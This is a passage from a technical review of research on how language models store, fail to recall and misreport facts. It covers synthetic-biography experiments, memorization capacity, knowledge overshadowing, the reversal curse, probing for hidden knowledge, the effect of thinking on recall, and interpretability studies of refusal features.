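To see what had changed, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to read a person's employer from the model's internal activity at several points in the biography. After training on single biographies, the probe was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared, when it became almost perfect. The model had tied the employer to the preceding details, such as the birth date and university, instead of to the name, so the name alone did little to retrieve it. After training on varied biographies, the probe could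 read all six facts almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them. The results for birth dates support this explanation. Birth dates came right after the name in the single biographies, and the models answered 33% of birth-date questions correctly, a far higher share than for the other facts.

For real models, 9.7% is probably too pessimistic. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave varied biographies to only some of the people, accuracy also rose for the others. Real pretraining text includes many well-documented people, and the text about them may help a model learn to attach facts to names in general.

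Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar invented people to follow learning over time. They trained a model with 44 million parameters, usually on 64,000 people, and tested it on sentences with wording not used for that person in training. Their baseline was the lowest penalty a model could get using only how common each birthplace or employer is, without any information about individuals.

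The model reached this baseline quickly and then stopped improving. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The model started learning facts about individuals only after the plateau. During the plateau, it was developing the attention patterns that link a name to the place where the fact is needed. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had finished its plateau, the new model had no plateau.

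A model on the plateau behaves like the good forecaster who doesn't know someone's birthday. Zucchet and colleagues then tested the model on 16,000 people absent from its training data. As soon as it began to learn facts about the people in that data, it became overconfident about the new people. Its penalty on them rose above the baseline, so it would have predicted better by ignoring their names.

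The model's predictions for strangers were also badly calibrated, a failure beyond the one in Kalai and colleagues' theorem, where even a perfectly calibrated model produces false dates. One possible reason is that nearly everyone in the training data appeared repeatedly, whereas real pretraining introduces new names all the time, so the model had little chance to learn to make less confident predictions about new names. But Zucchet and colleagues report that progressively enlarging the population made little difference, which counts against this explanation. The model was still less confident about strangers than about people it had learned.

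Later training can also damage stored facts. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, its performance on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Further training on people it had already seen did not cause this collapse. The researchers reproduced the collapse in a simple MLP with no attention, which suggests that new associations interfere with old ones in the MLP layers.

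### How much fits, and what gets left out

A model might lack a fact because it has no capacity left to store it. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits a model can store, where one bit can record the answer to one yes-or-no question. Their models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data and estimated the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

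Allen-Zhu and Li's data has 67,200 possible birth dates, so storing one takes about 16 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that requires about eight parameters, not counting those needed to store the name. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

Even these figures may be too low. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies trained their models too little and tuned them too loosely. Basareh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times, and looked for the shortest vectors that allowed perfect recall. The required length grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But the embedding table, which they count separately, grew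 along with the facts, so the result doesn't mean that a model of fixed size can hold exponentially more of them. Random facts can't be compressed, so with enough of them most of the information must be stored in that table, much as in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*.

When a large model lacks a particular birthday, limited capacity is therefore probably not the reason. How often the fact appears, and what else is in the training text, seem to matter more. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies with junk text, which made up seven of every eight training tokens. The junk cut the amount the model stored by a factor of 20 when it saw each fact 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 when it saw each fact 1,000 times. At 100 exposures, putting a special token in front of the biographies, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced the factor from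 20 to 2.

The pretraining loss explains why models learn frequent facts better than rare ones. Each time a birthday appears, a model that has stored it has a loss about 5.9 lower than one that spreads its prediction evenly over the calendar. Storing a birthday that appears 1,000 times therefore lowers the total loss by about 5,900, compared with 5.9 for one that appears once. If a model can't learn everything, it predicts better by keeping the frequent facts. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how frequent facts change the weights strongly and consistently during training, while rare ones do so sparsely and erratically. For a rare fact, a model can often lower its loss more by predicting a common continuation than by learning the correct one.

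Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested the effect of frequency on scholarly references. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of published works and others fewer than 50. Software then checked each reference's title, authors, year and other details. For the main analysis they used 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

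quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality.

The idea behind the formula is that a model has to represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the representations overlap, and recalling one concept brings in some noise from the others. Two random directions in n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, so four times as many dimensions would halve the noise. A fact's signal grows with its frequency, and the model recalls the fact if the signal is stronger than the noise. Smith and colleagues say that this picture motivates their formula but that other explanations could also fit the data.

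Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent citations because they store titles unreliably. Smith and colleagues counted works per topic, not how often each title appeared in training, so their results can't separate titles that a model never saw from titles that it failed to keep. The effect of model size is more informative, because if two models are trained on similar text and only the larger one gives real references, the smaller one had access to the information but failed to store or retrieve it.

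### When a common fact displaces a rare one

A model sometimes replaces a rarer fact with one particular, more common fact. Researchers call this knowledge overshadowing, an idea developed in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. It named Kaplan, who wrote a much better-known paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay.

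To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on two groups of artificial sequences, one between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. The groups shared most of their tokens, and a short distinguishing part determined the ending, as "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". The team measured how often a model gave the common ending to a rare prompt, relative to how often it gave that ending to a common prompt. This relative rate rose in line with the logarithm of the frequency ratio between the groups. It also rose when the shared part was longer and when the model was larger.

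The loss may again explain this. If a model ignores the distinguishing part and gives each ending a probability equal to its overall frequency, its average loss on the ending is about 0.64 when one group is twice as common as the other, but only about 0.06 when it is 100 times as common. Learning to separate the two groups would therefore reduce the loss much less in the second case.

The training data in this experiment contained no false statements, and the model had seen a definite ending for every prompt, so neither false nor missing data can explain the errors. The errors are failures both to predict the ending and to keep two stored associations apart. Zhang and colleagues argue that this can happen to a fact that isn't rare if a related fact is much more common.

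Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models, which seems to conflict with Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models recall references better. Both could be true, because a larger model might answer more questions correctly and still confuse closely related facts more often. But Zhang and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the trend may not continue in today's much larger models.

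Some of the overshadowed facts could still be recovered without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that hides the words likely to be overshadowed, checks which answers the model favors without them, and lowers the probability of those answers. On their own test of overshadowed facts, this raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-chat from 20.8% to 46.8%.

### Does this show that models represent knowledge?

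Zucchet and colleagues define knowledge as information that a model has stored about its training data, independently of the original wording. Models trained on varied biographies clearly have knowledge in this sense. They answer new questions about people in their training data, and a probe can extract the facts from their internal activity. A version of the prediction account that denies that models store facts is therefore wrong.

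The people in these experiments are invented, but the models stored their employers and birthdays as they would have stored true ones, because the training loss is the same for both. The experiments show that models store what their training text associates with a name, and whether that amounts to knowledge about the world depends on the text's accuracy. They don't show that models hallucinate because the lookup breaks down. For a name with no stored facts, the ordinary steps of enrichment and extraction might still run and produce an answer based on whatever the name most resembles. Zucchet and colleagues found that models were overconfident about unfamiliar people, which would fit this explanation, though they didn't trace those answers step by step.

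The storage and prediction accounts of hallucination are compatible, and to some extent they describe one process at different levels. Allen-Zhu and Li used the standard next-token loss, and their models developed a lookup that nobody had built in, because storing facts made the text easier to predict. The same loss favors frequent facts over rare ones, and in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment it produced knowledge and overconfidence at the same time. The training objective therefore explains why a model stores facts and which ones it tends to keep, while the storage explains which questions it gets wrong.

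Two models can predict their training text equally well but store the facts in it differently. Allen-Zhu and Li trained one model on a single biography of each person and another on varied biographies. Both had the same objective and predicted their training text almost perfectly, but the first answered 9.7% of the questions correctly and the second 96.6%. The first model was bad at predicting answers, but only probing how the models stored the facts shows why. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that developers rewrite rare but important documents in several ways before pretraining, which changes how a model stores the facts without changing its training objective.

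## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model can store a fact in its weights and still answer a question about it wrongly. In the experiments with invented biographies, researchers could check what a model had learned because they had written its training text. Outsiders testing a commercial model usually see neither its training data nor its weights, so they have to judge from its answers whether a fact is absent or stored but not recalled. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues make this judgment for each fact separately.

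### Testing storage and recall separately

The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very likely include in pretraining data. One fact comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The article mentions the band before Paterson.

Each fact has ten questions. Two are the encoding tests described earlier, in which the model is given the article's opening, cut off just before Paterson's name. In one test it continues the text, and in the other it answers a question about the bassist.

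Four questions test knowledge without any text from the article. Two direct questions name the band and ask for the bassist, and two reversed questions name the bassist and ask for the band. In each direction, one question stays close to the article's wording and the other is phrased as a user might type it. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Calderon and colleagues asked 13 models every question eight times with thinking, where the model writes intermediate text before its final answer, and eight times without. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded more than four million answers. A model passes a question if more than half of its answers are correct, leaving out partly correct and ungradable ones.

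A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding questions without thinking, since thinking might let it work out the answer from other facts. A fact counts as known if the model passes all four knowledge questions. Together, the tests give five profiles:

- **Encoding failure:** the model has not encoded the fact and does not know it, even with thinking.
- **Recall failure:** the model has encoded the fact but does not know it, even with thinking.
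- **Recall with thinking:** the model has encoded the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- **Direct recall:** the model has encoded the fact and knows it without thinking.
- **Inference without encoding:** the model has not encoded the fact but knows it with thinking, perhaps by deducing it from other facts.

The table shows the share of facts in each profile for five of the models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
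|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not recall without it, and less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

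Recall improved with size in the Gemma 3 family. The smallest model directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the largest about 47%. Calderon and colleagues conclude from the same family that larger models store more facts but do not necessarily recall them better. Recall failures did rise from 13% of all facts in the smallest model to 32% in the largest, but the largest model had also stored far more facts that it could fail to recall.

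### How the scoring widens the gap

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two encoding questions, but as known only if it passes all four knowledge questions. Suppose a hypothetical model has a 90% chance of passing any question, whatever its type, and its results on different questions are independent. It would pass at least one encoding question for 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts, and all four knowledge questions for 0.9⁴ = 66%. About 34% of facts would then count as encoded but not known, roughly the same as GPT-5's actual figure, even though the hypothetical model is exactly as good at recall as at completion.

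Independence is an extreme assumption. If the model always passed either all the questions about a fact or none of them, it would encode and know the same 90% of facts, and the gap would disappear. Real models fall between these two extremes.

The asymmetry is deliberate. One correct answer is good evidence that a fact is in the weights, and it is reasonable to expect a model that knows a fact to answer correctly when the question's wording or direction changes. But "not recalled" then covers every encoded fact for which the model misses even one of the four questions. If a model can name Love and Money's bassist but not Paterson's band, the fact gets the same label as it would if the model failed in both directions.

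In the paper's other results, GPT-5 without thinking passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. Adding the reversed questions lowers the share to about 65%, so roughly half of GPT-5's gap comes from requiring both directions. The other half is about one encoded fact in six, which GPT-5 could not reliably produce even when asked in the same direction as Wikipedia. Some of that half may also come from the scoring, because the model had to pass both direct questions but only one encoding question. It would be fairer to compare the pass rates on a single encoding question and a single direct question.

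Calderon and colleagues checked several other choices:

- They tried five other pass marks. Even at 99%, the best models had encoded nearly all the facts, and thinking remained necessary for more than 10% of them.
- Three ways of treating partly correct and ungradable answers gave similar profiles.
- A second grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 answers.
- With eight answers per question, resampling changed the share of facts passed by no more than about half a percentage point either way.
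- They inspected 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 for poor quality.

These checks make it unlikely that noisy grading or sampling produced the gap, but they keep the same one-of-two and four-of-four rules. Thinking helps mostly with encoded facts, which is better evidence that the encoding test measures storage. Even this evidence has a weakness, because a fact on which the model already passes three of the four questions needs only one more success to count as known, and such near misses are probably more common among encoded facts.

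A model might also guess the answer from the article's opening, which averages 116 words. Calderon and colleagues selected facts that were hard to guess, and Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of them, so a weak model can rarely guess the answer from the opening, though a stronger model could be better at it.

The 95–98% figure applies only to facts prominent enough to appear in Wikipedia. A birthday mentioned only on one obscure personal page could easily be missing from the same models.

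The completion test, which provides the strongest evidence for the representation account, uses ordinary next-token prediction to check whether a model has stored a fact. If a model completes the article with "Bobby Paterson" but fails to name him when asked, the fact was in its training data and is still stored in its weights. The model predicts badly when asked because it stored the fact in a form that the question doesn't let it retrieve. This differs from the error in Kalai and colleagues' singleton bound, where even a perfect memory could not supply the answer.

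### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, taken from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, taken from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. In ten of the 13 models, the gap between rare and popular facts was much larger for recall than for encoding.

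Most errors that leading models make about rare Wikipedia facts now seem to come from failed recall rather than, as usually explained, from the models never having stored the facts. Rarity still affects storage, however. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode 5.5% of the rare facts and 0.5% of the popular ones. Its encoding failure rate was therefore 11 times as high for rare facts, while its recall failure rate was only 2.4 times as high. The encoding gap looks small partly because the model encoded close to 100% of both groups. Page views are also only a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training text.

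Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, which narrowed the gap between the two but did not close it.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they fine-tuned models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each celebrity's name appeared either always before the description or always after it. When they tested the models in the opposite order, the models were no more likely to produce the right completion than random words.

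One simple explanation is next-token training. Training on the sentence about Barrington rewards a model for predicting the film from her name, but never for predicting her name from the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this with a comparison of training objectives. GLM, which learns by filling in blanks in a text, reached about 80% accuracy on a reversed task, while Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

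In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. This greatly improved performance on tasks that reverse the order in which a fact was learned. They argue that more data alone will not solve the problem, because most facts appear rarely and a rare fact may never appear in the other order.

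The effect is much smaller in Calderon and colleagues' results. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9% of its encoded facts and the reversed questions for 74%. Thinking reduced this gap from nine percentage points to two. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that web pages describe real bands and bassists in both orders, whereas the invented celebrities were described in only one.

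In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models found them easier. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. But the options in a reversed question include "Love and Money", so a model could pick it by checking which of the four bands is associated with Paterson, using only the link from band to bassist. Multiple choice therefore shows that the model can use the stored fact, but not that it has a link from bassist to band.

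Thinking may help in a similar way, by letting the model list candidate bands and check each one. If so, next-token training would explain why the model learns the link in only one direction, and the representation account would explain why a question asked in the other direction fails.

### Answers that a model never gives

Researchers can sometimes identify a correct answer from a model's internal activity even when the model almost never produces that answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) calls this hidden knowledge and defines it by how well different methods rank possible answers.

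For each question, every correct candidate answer is paired with every plausible wrong one. A method's knowledge score, K, is the share of pairs in which it ranks the correct answer higher. If there is one correct answer and four wrong ones, and the method ranks the correct answer above three of them, K is 0.75. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, while internal methods can also use its internal activity. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method scores clearly higher than every external one.

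Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question. Their internal method was a probe trained on about 2,000 other questions. One external method used the probability the model assigned to an answer, and another showed the model an answer and measured how likely the model was to call it true.

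The probe scored higher than every external method on all three models. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer on 9% of the questions, although the model had never produced it.

Recognizing an answer is easier than producing one, but that does not explain the whole gap, because one of the external methods also showed the model each answer. The probe was also trained on 2,000 questions with known answers, while the external methods had no such training, so some of the gap may reflect what the probe learned about which answers tend to be right. Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparent hidden knowledge may simply be knowledge the model can produce in the right context. Their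 own encoding test supplies such a context.

The 9% figure also suggests that sampling more answers would not easily recover these facts. Gekhman and colleagues raised accuracy by a relative 12% by letting the probe choose among the sampled answers. They estimate that accuracy could rise a further 40% if the models ever produced the correct answers that the probe ranks first.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

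Simhi and colleagues label errors from ignorance HK− and errors despite knowledge HK+. *HACK*, a later paper by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), also distinguishes errors that a model makes with high certainty from those it makes with low certainty.

In one study, researchers asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each trivia question six times. They treated a model as knowing the answer if all six of its answers were right, and as not knowing it if all six were wrong. Few questions fell in between. They then repeated the questions each model knew, using prompts that told it to be truthful, gave it a persona, or imitated ordinary user requests. The models got about 4–6% of these questions wrong on TriviaQA and 7–14% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Llama, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic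 fox when told to be truthful and accurate.

To check their labels, the researchers used steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity while it runs. For the vector, they used the average difference between the activity behind correct answers and wrong ones. Steering cannot supply a missing fact, so it should mainly help when the model has the answer. It corrected 13–21% of the errors despite knowledge and 5–7% of those from ignorance.

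The difference supports the labels, but six wrong answers are weak evidence that a model hasn't stored the right one. *Inside-Out* found signs of stored answers even after a thousand failed attempts to produce them, so some of the errors HACK labels "ignorant" may also be failures of recall.

HACK's results can be reconciled with Calderon and colleagues' finding that wording made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. Those tests compared overall success rates, and a model could fail on different facts under each wording and still have the same total. HACK looked for individual answers that changed, and used smaller models and a wider range of prompts.

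Models gave between 9% and 43% of their wrong answers about stored facts with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. Measures included the probability of the answer's first token and whether repeated answers agreed in meaning. The high-certainty errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. They are hard to explain as sensible predictions about an unknown fact, because the models strongly favored one wrong answer to a question they could answer correctly in another form.

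*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the July 2026 study that asked models to choose between two scientists, finds that larger models, too, make errors despite having the relevant knowledge. Each of its 2,925 questions describes someone in terms that fit both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, one description fits both Albert Einstein and the physicist Edward Witten until it says that the person never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Separate yes/no questions ask whether each man won the prize.

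Across eight model configurations, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In 36% to 80% of the errors, the model had answered both yes/no questions correctly. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, six configurations made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could therefore compare the scientists well when given the facts, but had difficulty applying the decisive fact from memory.

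The researchers suggest that the errors occur when strong associations between a person and an award or a field override the description. They did not measure how often those associations occur in training text, so this explanation is untested. A general preference for famous names does not explain the errors, because every configuration did better when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

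Missing knowledge could have contributed to more errors than the few that came with both yes/no answers wrong. One question always has the answer yes and the other no, so a model that knows neither fact and says "no" to both still gets one right. In the Claude configuration with low thinking, 266 of the 699 errors came with one yes/no answer right and nine with neither right, so missing knowledge could have contributed to up to 39% of them.

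*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by the kind of question that produced them. Its benchmark has 9,448 items in four groups, designed to test missing knowledge, wrong or outdated knowledge, faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions. The missing-knowledge items include questions about invented entities, private information and recent news. All 24 models tested had lower error rates on missing-knowledge items than on wrong-knowledge items.

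PRISM has no separate category for facts that a model has stored but fails to recall. Its missing-knowledge group also includes 254 items from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions, and a model that gets one of these wrong may well have stored the answer. Sorting by question works only if an item tests the same weakness in every model. HACK gives reason to doubt this, because two models' errors had little overlap even on questions whose answers both had stored. PRISM can compare models on different kinds of task, but it cannot show why a model got a particular fact wrong.

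### Why thinking helps recall

Recalling the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested should not require several steps of reasoning, so it is surprising that thinking helps so much. The researchers considered three explanations. Thinking might make answers more varied, which would raise the chance that at least one of eight answers is right. It might let the model deduce the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model retrieve a fact that it has already stored.

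Calderon and colleagues favor the explanation that thinking helps models retrieve facts they have already encoded. Models trained to think gave correct answers more consistently when thinking was on, which greater variety in their answers would not explain. Thinking did little for facts the models had not encoded, although deduction should have helped with those too. The researchers only prompted the Gemma 3 models to think step by step. Those models became more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to be right consistently, so the benefit may depend on training.

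To test how this retrieval works, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, used models whose thinking they could switch on and off. They measured the share of questions for which at least one of up to 100 answers was right. With thinking on, this share rose for every model and dataset, and in some cases nearly doubled. Questions labeled as complex did not benefit more than simple ones, which again suggests that the gain comes from recall.

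Part of the gain comes from extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on single answers still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a simpler set. Including the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. But on SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and filler never matched real thinking.

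The rest of the gain seems to come from related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had written while thinking and removed any that revealed the answer. They then turned thinking off and put the short list of remaining facts in the prompt, which recovered most of the gain. For Love and Money, recalling other details about the band might make Paterson's name easier to retrieve, much as the article's opening does in the encoding test.

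Thinking can help the model recall a stored fact, but it can also lead to a new error, because the model can invent these related facts. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check each fact in the thinking text. Final answers were substantially more likely to be wrong when the text contained a false fact, and favoring attempts without false facts improved accuracy.

Models do not automatically think in the way that best helps recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models recalled facts better when a prompt explicitly told them to think step by step. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers also improved their recall. Training on other kinds of reasoning can make recall worse. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on worked math problems, its error rate on math fell from 95% to 89%, but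 its error rate on PRISM's wrong-knowledge items rose from 43% to 67%.

Thinking also takes time and computing power, and the leading models in Calderon and colleagues' study needed it for only about 10–20% of the facts. To use it only where necessary, a model would have to detect when its first answer is unreliable.

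## Whether a model registers what it does not know

A model could detect an unreliable answer by registering that a name is unfamiliar or that the answer is probably false. Recognizing unfamiliar names doesn't guarantee that it can recognize false answers, because a model can know a name without having stored the fact the user wants, or recall something closely tied to the name that is the wrong answer. Researchers have good evidence that models register unfamiliar names, but much weaker evidence that they register falsehood.

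### How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, when a user asks about a person. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they typically serve several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a stand-in for the model's MLP layers, built from 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They labeled features by looking at the text that activates them, and mapped how the active features strengthen or weaken one another on a given prompt. They then tested the map by turning features up or down in the original model.

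Without the chat format, Haiku behaves like a base model. It continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Like a date for an unknown birthday, this is a reasonable guess for a text predictor. In the role of assistant, Haiku instead apologized and replied that it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. The map explains the difference as follows:

1. The chat format activates "can't answer" features, which push the model toward an apology. They seem to be on by default for every question to the assistant.
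2. The name "Michael Batkin" activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. A general feature for first names contributes too, so these also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.
3. Features related to sports push the model toward naming a sport, but for Batkin the push toward an apology is stronger.
4. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

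The assistant refuses by default unless it recognizes something. This circuit doesn't need to detect that a fact is missing, because a missing fact normally leaves the refusal in place.

The interventions mostly supported this picture. Turning up the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Turning them down on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they publish the successes, so the circuit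 is only an example, and we can't infer from it how often the mechanism occurs.

### When the name is familiar but the fact is not

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, it replied that it could not confidently name one.

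None of the "known answer" features the researchers had identified was active on the Batson question. Turning them on made Haiku invent a paper. On the Karpathy question, several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the "known answer" and "known entity" features down far enough, Haiku refused. The model probably recognized Karpathy's name, which switched off the refusal, and then produced a plausible deep-learning paper.

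Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a case where the model did not know the answer, but one wrong answer can't establish that. Haiku may have stored the title of a real Karpathy paper and failed to recall it. Either way, the circuit would be at fault, because it responded to the familiar name rather than to whether the model could produce the title. DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays for Adam Kalai could have the same cause, if his name was familiar from his papers but the model had not learned his birthday.

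### Familiar and unfamiliar names in other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related features in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They then gave each feature a score:

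s = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

A feature that is active on every known entity and no unknown one scores 1. To find a signal that was not specific to one type of entity, such as films, the researchers chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest. They reversed the score to find features for unknown entities. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-entity features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

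Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model and tested them in the assistant version on 100 questions about unknown entities. Turning up the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B raised the refusal rate to nearly 100%. Editing the weights so that the model could no longer write to that feature greatly reduced refusals. Turning up the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly and could make the model invent facts about a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own, so these too were strong interventions.

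Pretraining alone seems to have produced the familiarity signal, and post-training then connected it to refusal. Training on text prediction favors such a signal because a model predicts better when it relies on stored associations for familiar names and on general patterns for unfamiliar ones. The signal also affects recall. According to Geva and colleagues, attention in the upper layers extracts the answer from the vector at the subject's name. Ferrando and colleagues found that these attention components focus more on known names than on unknown ones, and that turning up the unknown-entity feature weakened this focus even for known names.

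The models make poor use of the signal when asked directly whether they know something. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, and it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown ones. Turning up the unknown-entity feature for known names made "yes" less likely. The signal therefore influences the model's reports about its knowledge, but normally not enough to make them accurate.

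### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Recognizing a name is less useful than knowing whether a particular answer is right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. The larger models' estimates were well calibrated, and they improved when the prompt included several of the model's own answers to the question.

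"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes models trained to predict the probability that they know the answer to a question, before proposing one. The predicted probabilities rose, as they should, when the prompt included a relevant source text or a hint. The ability to make these predictions carried over partly to new kinds of task, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated there.

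In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect when Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave wrong answers. They measured success with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The signal was strongest at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". A probe there reached 0.85 on trivia questions for the assistant version of Mistral and 0.83 for that of Llama. A probe at the end of the question, before the model began to answer, still reached 0.76 and 0.77, so the models' internal activity partly reflects whether they are about to be wrong.

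Much of this information is also available without a probe. The lowest score the model gave any token in its answer predicted errors on the trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.75 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. For Llama, the probe improved little on this for plain factual questions. Its advantage was much larger on a test of gender bias, where it scored above 0.9 and no method based on the model's output did better than 0.63.

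Ferrando and colleagues also found that one feature in a small Gemma assistant predicted the model's errors with an AUROC of about 0.73. The feature was active just before the answer, but the model answered anyway.

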